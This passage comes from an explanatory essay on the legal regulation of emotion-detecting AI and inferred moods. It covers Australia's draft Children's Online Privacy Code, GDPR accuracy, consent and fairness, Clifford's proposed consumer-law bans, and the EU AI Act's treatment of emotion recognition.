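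Because nobody can yet answer that, the authors adopt a precautionary principle from the legal scholar Eva Lievens, under which lawmakers should act on some scientific indication of serious harm before the proof is complete. The authors recommend a legal ban on profiling children for advertising unless a company can clearly show that the profiling is in the child's best interests. The Irish data protection authority had proposed this approach in a 2020 draft, and the authors preferred it to the British regulator's code, which only requires services to switch profiling off by default and allows an exception for a compelling reason. The United Nations Committee on the Rights of the Child had also called for a ban on commercial profiling of children by their "actual or inferred characteristics". Such a ban would make it unnecessary to decide whether a child's low mood is health information.

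In the article, the authors also argued for less reliance on parental consent. The ACCC had recommended that companies obtain a guardian's consent whenever they collect a child's information. The authors thought this could be a step backwards, because under the OAIC's guidelines children could already consent if they were mature enough, and those aged 15 or over were presumed to be. They wanted older teenagers to have more say, and companies to make reasonable efforts to check that parents had given weight to the child's views. They also called for assessments of how data practices affect children's rights, with input from children.

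The 2023 Review Report came close to the main recommendation with Proposal 20.6, which would prohibit targeting children unless it is in their best interests. *Best Interests & Targeting* (2024), a policy briefing by the digital policy group Reset.Tech Australia, describes the proposal and notes that the government agreed to it in principle. The 2024 Act did not include it and left the details of children's privacy to the Children's Online Privacy Code. The OAIC published a draft of the Code on 31 March 2026 and must register it by 10 December.

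The draft meets several of the requests. *OAIC consults on new Children's Online Privacy Code* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mallesons, reports that services may by default collect only what is "strictly necessary" from a child. They must obtain time-limited consent for secondary uses, from a parent if the child is under 15 and otherwise from the child. Services must also build the child's best interests into their data practices, and the National Law Review (2026) describes "unprecedented obligations" for those that market directly to children. The Lawyer Mag's *OAIC publishes Children's Online Privacy Code draft* (2026) reports that services must assess the privacy impact of new services that children are likely to use and publish a register of the assessments. The Australian Child Rights Taskforce, a coalition of children's rights groups, welcomed the draft, partly because the OAIC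 had consulted children while writing it.

The article's central request, a presumption against profiling, is harder to find in these duties. Companies would collect only necessary data by default and ask permission for anything more, which resembles the British approach that the authors considered too weak. If the OAIC strictly enforces the rules on best interests and direct marketing, they could have nearly the same effect as a ban. But a 15-year-old could still be asked to consent to a secondary use, and the article's main objection to consent was that children struggle to understand what advertising companies do with their data.

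The Code's scope may be a further limit. OAIC says it applies to providers of social media and certain other online services that children are likely to access. The article also addressed the advertising networks and exchanges behind those services, which children never visit and which may not count as providers under the Code. Restrictions on what a game or social network can collect and pass on would still reduce the data those networks and exchanges receive.

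Industry groups have concentrated on how the Code would work in practice. *Online Children's Privacy Code Consultation* (2026), from ADMA, Australia's data-driven marketing association, reports broad support for better protection but calls for clear, workable guidance. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026) had earlier addressed age checks and the test for whether children are likely to use a service. Both matter to general services, which might have to check every adult's age to identify the children, so a privacy code could lead them to collect more personal information. On its *Children's Online Privacy Code* page, the OAIC responds to the broader worry about restricting access by saying that it wants to protect children within the digital world, not keep them out of it. ADMA expects a separate analysis of the Code's costs and benefits before the OAIC completes the Code.

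In a submission that cites the 2021 article, researchers at Queensland University of Technology point out that the government originally meant the Code to build on the fair and reasonable test. They urge Parliament to pass that test so that the Code can achieve its aims. Without it, the Code must rely on the existing principles, including a collection rule that does not expressly mention inferences.

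## Accuracy, consent, fairness and bans as further protections

A company that infers someone's mood must still follow the GDPR's general rules, even if the mood falls outside the sensitive categories. Budapest Bank broke several of these rules. Clifford concluded in his thesis that data protection law cannot deal with the commercial use of emotions on its own, and he proposed using EU consumer law to ban some uses.

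### When the inference is wrong

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. Many emotion detection systems start from psychologist Paul Ekman's list of six basic emotions: happiness, sadness, surprise, fear, anger and disgust. Valcke and colleagues report that this list has been heavily criticised for oversimplifying emotional states. Someone who is both relieved and embarrassed, for example, fits none of the six labels. They think the main alternatives to Ekman's list also have problems. They also cite the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, which warns that such technology revives physiognomy, the pseudoscience of reading character from faces.

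Pereira and Rodrigues (2025) add in *Emotion Recognition Technology and Fundamental Rights* that people express emotions differently across cultures and even within the same social setting. They conclude that the idea of a stable match between expression and feeling "lacks consistent empirical support".

Even a test that works well can be wrong about most of the people it flags. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 people have some trait, and a test gives the right answer for 90% of those who have it and 90% of those who do not. The test would flag 140 people, 95 of whom do not have the trait.

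| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the trait | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Do not have it | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged people, or 32%, have the trait. Because the trait is rare, the test wrongly flags more people (10% of the 950 without it, or 95) than it correctly flags (90% of the 50 with it, or 45). If half the group had the trait, the same error rates would make 90% of the flags right. The company could truthfully advertise its test as 90% accurate, although a test that never flagged anyone would be right 95% of the time.

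The 95 people wrongly flagged have rights to see their data, correct them and have them erased. Valcke and colleagues doubt that these rights help much, because using them takes considerable effort and is becoming harder. A person must first suspect that a profile exists, and Budapest Bank's callers had no reason to. To correct it, a caller would then have to show that she was not angry during a call months earlier.

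The law may also define accuracy too narrowly to help her. In *Nowak*, the Court of Justice held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. An exam candidate therefore cannot "correct" wrong answers, because they accurately record what he knew at the time. A company could similarly argue that "32% likely to be depressed" is an accurate record of a calculation, even if the man it describes is not depressed. Clifford chose emotional AI as the case study for his 2023 talk on inaccurate inferences because doubts about its accuracy are well documented.

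Valcke and colleagues point out that making the technology more accurate may require more invasive surveillance, since a system needs context to interpret what it detects. To tell whether a caller is angry or always speaks loudly, a bank might have to analyse all her earlier calls.

Surveillance can also change people's behaviour when its conclusions are wrong. People who believe that a system is reading their emotions may avoid certain places or hide their reactions, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Valcke and colleagues are particularly concerned about people's ability to present themselves differently to different audiences. A system that claimed to detect deliberately hidden feelings could destroy that ability even if it did not work, as long as people believed it did. Valcke and colleagues rely here on general research about surveillance and do not measure how strong the effect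 is for emotional AI.

In *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies*, Prégent (2026) questions whether accuracy should be the goal. She challenges the assumption that social life would benefit if people's feelings were more transparent, and defends the social value of emotional expressions. A polite smile at a dull story is useful partly because nobody checks whether it is sincere.

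### Consent and control

Consent leaves people to decide for themselves what to accept, and Clifford's thesis gives several reasons to doubt that they decide well. He cites Luke Stark's idea of "data myopia," in which each act of sharing feels harmless, so people overlook the profile that gradually builds up. Emotional AI could make this worse, because a company that knows when someone is tired or lonely could choose that moment to ask for more data, then use the new data to time its next request.

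Stark suggested designing software so that people feel the consequences of sharing data. Clifford thought the idea deserved research but called it wishful thinking to expect companies to adopt it against their commercial interests. He pointed to a 2018 Norwegian Consumer Council report, which found that Facebook, Google and Microsoft used default settings and slanted wording to steer users towards sharing more.

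Clifford nevertheless wants the law to keep treating people as rational choosers. He calls this a "functional fiction", an assumption that is often false but necessary for liberal law. The legal scholar David Arkush proposed abandoning it and studying what makes people happy. Clifford replied that the state would then have to decide what people ought to want, and that emotion influences legislators too.

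He develops the defence in his 2024 book. Its sixth chapter, *The Limits of Data Protection Law* (2024), separates the conceptual value of control from its instrumental role, which is to protect people in practice. The evidence that people click through consent requests counts heavily against that instrumental role. It does not disprove the conceptual value, which concerns why people should have a say over their data at all. According to *Book talk*, an event announcement from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR), the book uses scholarship on law and emotion to clarify both.

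In the same chapter, Clifford distinguishes the limitations of data protection law as a regulatory instrument from its limits as one framework among many. For example, if a shop legally raises its prices for anxious customers, the fault may lie with consumer law.

The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone makes the opposing case in *The Privacy Fallacy* (2023). He argues that consent covers the information people disclose, but not what companies infer by combining that information with other data. For instance, the supermarket's loyalty card holder agreed to share her purchases but could not have known that a model would infer a pregnancy from them. Cofone would instead make companies liable for the harm they cause, whether or not the person consented.

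A rule could meet part of this objection by requiring consent to the inference itself, as the Australian regulator does when it treats a sensitive inference as a new collection. But that works only if the company knows in advance what it will infer. X could not have asked users for permission to infer their politics if nobody there knew the recommender was doing so. Cofone's argument is therefore strong against consent as a safeguard, but weaker against Clifford's claim about the value of control, because people may still want a say once they discover what a company has inferred.

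### Fairness

Fairness could protect people who consented without understanding what would follow. Article 5 of the GDPR requires companies to process personal data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner". Maynard and Harrington point out in *It’s just not fair! The ambiguity of GDPR fairness principle* that later articles spell out what makes processing lawful and transparent, but the regulation gives very little guidance on when it is fair.

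Clifford and Ausloos, in *Data protection and the role of fairness*, argue that fairness is distinct from the other data protection principles and has an overarching role. In his thesis, Clifford concludes that a company can therefore act unfairly even when it has a valid legal basis. The company must weigh the interests at stake before it starts processing data, and if a person later objects, it must weigh them again in light of her particular situation. A successful objection makes any further processing unlawful but doesn't affect the lawfulness of earlier processing.

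*Substantive fairness in the GDPR* similarly distinguishes between following the GDPR's procedures and treating people fairly. It draws on consumer, competition and non-discrimination law, as well as data protection law, for ways to judge whether people are treated fairly.

An advertiser could openly tell a man that it will estimate his mood, obtain his consent and then show him gambling advertisements on evenings when he seems low. This seems unfair even if the procedure is flawless. In his thesis, Clifford says it would be unfair to undermine people's decision-making to the point where they can be manipulated. But he thinks such extreme control over an individual is unlikely, even with perfect emotion detection, because the reason for a mood may matter more than the mood itself. A man who is low after a funeral may react differently from one who is bored. Clifford worries more about the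 combined effect on society if many companies adopt these techniques.

Companies are the first to judge whether their own conduct is fair. In the fairness chapter of the 2024 book, Clifford finds that data protection law gives them a great deal of freedom, arguably enough to avoid any real compliance. Fairness depends on context, and the companies judging it have little commitment to compliance. Australia's proposed "fair and reasonable" test would face some of the same difficulty.

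Impact assessments are meant to make this judgement more rigorous. Where processing is likely to create a high risk, Article 35 requires the controller to describe the processing beforehand, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and plan how to reduce the risks. If a high risk would remain, the controller must consult the regulator before going ahead. Clifford argues in his thesis that an assessment of emotion-detecting billboards in a public square would have to consider everyone who might pass, including children.

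Having to write an assessment forces a company to examine its plans, but Clifford doubts that a risk-based system can deal well with intangible harms such as loss of autonomy. The company that writes the assessment also stands to profit, and an outside check may come only when a regulator investigates.

### Banning some uses in advance

In his thesis, Clifford therefore looks for a way to rule out certain practices before any company has to weigh their fairness. The GDPR allows companies to collect data only for "legitimate" purposes. Clifford argues that a purpose that another law forbids is illegitimate from the start, and that neither consent nor a balancing of interests can make it legitimate.

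He suggests using the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an EU consumer law that includes a blacklist of practices that are unfair "in all circumstances". If EU legislators added specific uses of emotion detection to that blacklist, data protection authorities could treat those uses as illegitimate without first examining each company's legal basis.

Individual countries could not easily do this themselves. The directive sets a uniform level of protection, so only the EU can extend the blacklist. In *Breyer*, the Court of Justice also stopped Germany from excluding the GDPR's balancing test for a whole category of data (the case arose under the directive that preceded the GDPR). Germany did ban Cayla, an internet-connected doll, under a telecommunications law against clandestine recording. But Clifford notes that the ban covered a product rather than the practice behind it, and that people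 could still buy the doll in several other EU countries.

Clifford would forbid practices such as targeting vulnerable teenagers, tracking consumers with cookies designed to last permanently, and using manipulative interface designs known as dark patterns. He also notes that EU law restricts the promotion of prescription medicines, and asks whether advertisers should be free to target emotional states that reveal the conditions those medicines treat.

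Clifford leaves a full list to future interdisciplinary research, but suggests starting from the legal scholar Robert Baldwin's classification of nudges, which are techniques that steer people's choices. Some nudges help people think, some exploit an existing weakness, and the most extreme prevent reflection. Clifford accepts that the last two may differ only in degree. Since most advertising tries to persuade through emotion, a workable ban would need to describe the prohibited practices far more precisely than as "manipulation".

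Clifford acknowledges a weakness in the legal route. Courts apply consumer law by assuming an "average consumer" who is reasonably well informed and observant, which is a higher standard than data protection law sets for people. A court might therefore find that no blacklisted practice had occurred, even though the same conduct breached the GDPR.

EU legislators may not want such bans either. Their consumer law reforms let traders personalise prices automatically as long as they tell the customer. Clifford argues that at least some forms of price personalisation should have been on the blacklist, and that the reform gave certainty to industry rather than consumers.

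### New rights

Other scholars would add new fundamental rights. Valcke and colleagues survey these proposals without judging them:

- Shoshana Zuboff proposes a "right to the future tense", which would protect people's freedom to shape their own future from companies that predict and modify behaviour.
- Jan Christoph Bublitz wants a right to cognitive liberty, because freedom of thought has had little practical effect as a legal right.
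- Rinie van Est and Joost Gerritsen suggest a right not to be measured, analysed or coached, and another to meaningful human contact.
- Karen Yeung argues that manipulation may threaten a right to cognitive sovereignty, but does not define its content in detail.
- The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe has proposed guidelines that would recognise a right not to be manipulated.

Valcke and colleagues warn that new rights that merely restate existing ones could dilute them, though they do not assess the proposals individually. They recommend first examining what existing rights, including freedom of thought, cover. Clifford had urged the same restraint in his thesis.

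Wachter and Mittelstadt's right to reasonable inferences is more specific. It would apply to high-risk inferences, such as those that invade privacy or damage a reputation. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge inferences they considered unreasonable.

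Under this right, the company in the numerical illustration would have to justify using a test that is wrong about 68% of the people it flags. This clearly improves on the ordinary right to correction, which leaves each person to discover the error. The right would give less certain protection against the gambling advertiser, whose inference might be accurate, because the dispute would then be over whether its purpose is acceptable. A ban of the kind Clifford proposes would settle that question in advance, but only for the practices it lists.

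### The EU AI Act

After Clifford finished his thesis, the EU's AI Act banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the ban, which took effect on 2 February 2025, an employer may not, for example, use software to score its call centre staff on how cheerful they sound.

The Act's ban on emotion recognition does not cover customers. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which do not bind courts, a call centre may track its customers' anger without breaching this particular ban. Clifford's proposal concerned how businesses treat consumers, so the ban applies mainly outside the area he was writing about.

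The Act also leaves a gap for emotions inferred from text. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, and the Commission reads the workplace ban as limited to biometric data too. The Act's definition of biometric data is broader than the GDPR's because the data need not identify anyone uniquely. It can cover a face, a voice or a heartbeat, but not the content of what someone writes. *Affective Computing and Emotional Data* (Fabiano, 2025) describes the growing ability of large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude to recognise and respond to emotions. A chatbot that recognises distress from a user's words alone is not an emotion recognition system under the Act.

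The Act imposes lighter duties on emotion recognition that it does not ban, such as a shop camera that estimates customers' moods. Since 2 August 2026, businesses using such systems have generally had to tell people when they are exposed to them. The Act also classifies these systems as high-risk, which makes them subject to requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. Those requirements were due to apply from the same date, but negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027.

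Two other prohibitions come closer to Clifford's proposal, and both have applied since February 2025. One covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The other covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances. Neither depends on biometric data, so they could apply to advertising based on text or browsing history. But both apply only where significant harm has occurred or is reasonably likely, which would be hard to show for a single advertisement aimed at someone in a low mood.

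Teenagers have clearer protection under the Digital Services Act, which bars online platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. The ban covers much of Clifford's example of Facebook targeting vulnerable teenagers. Adults have no equivalent protection when an advertiser infers low mood from what they read and listen to, unless the profile counts as health data or reveals another sensitive trait.
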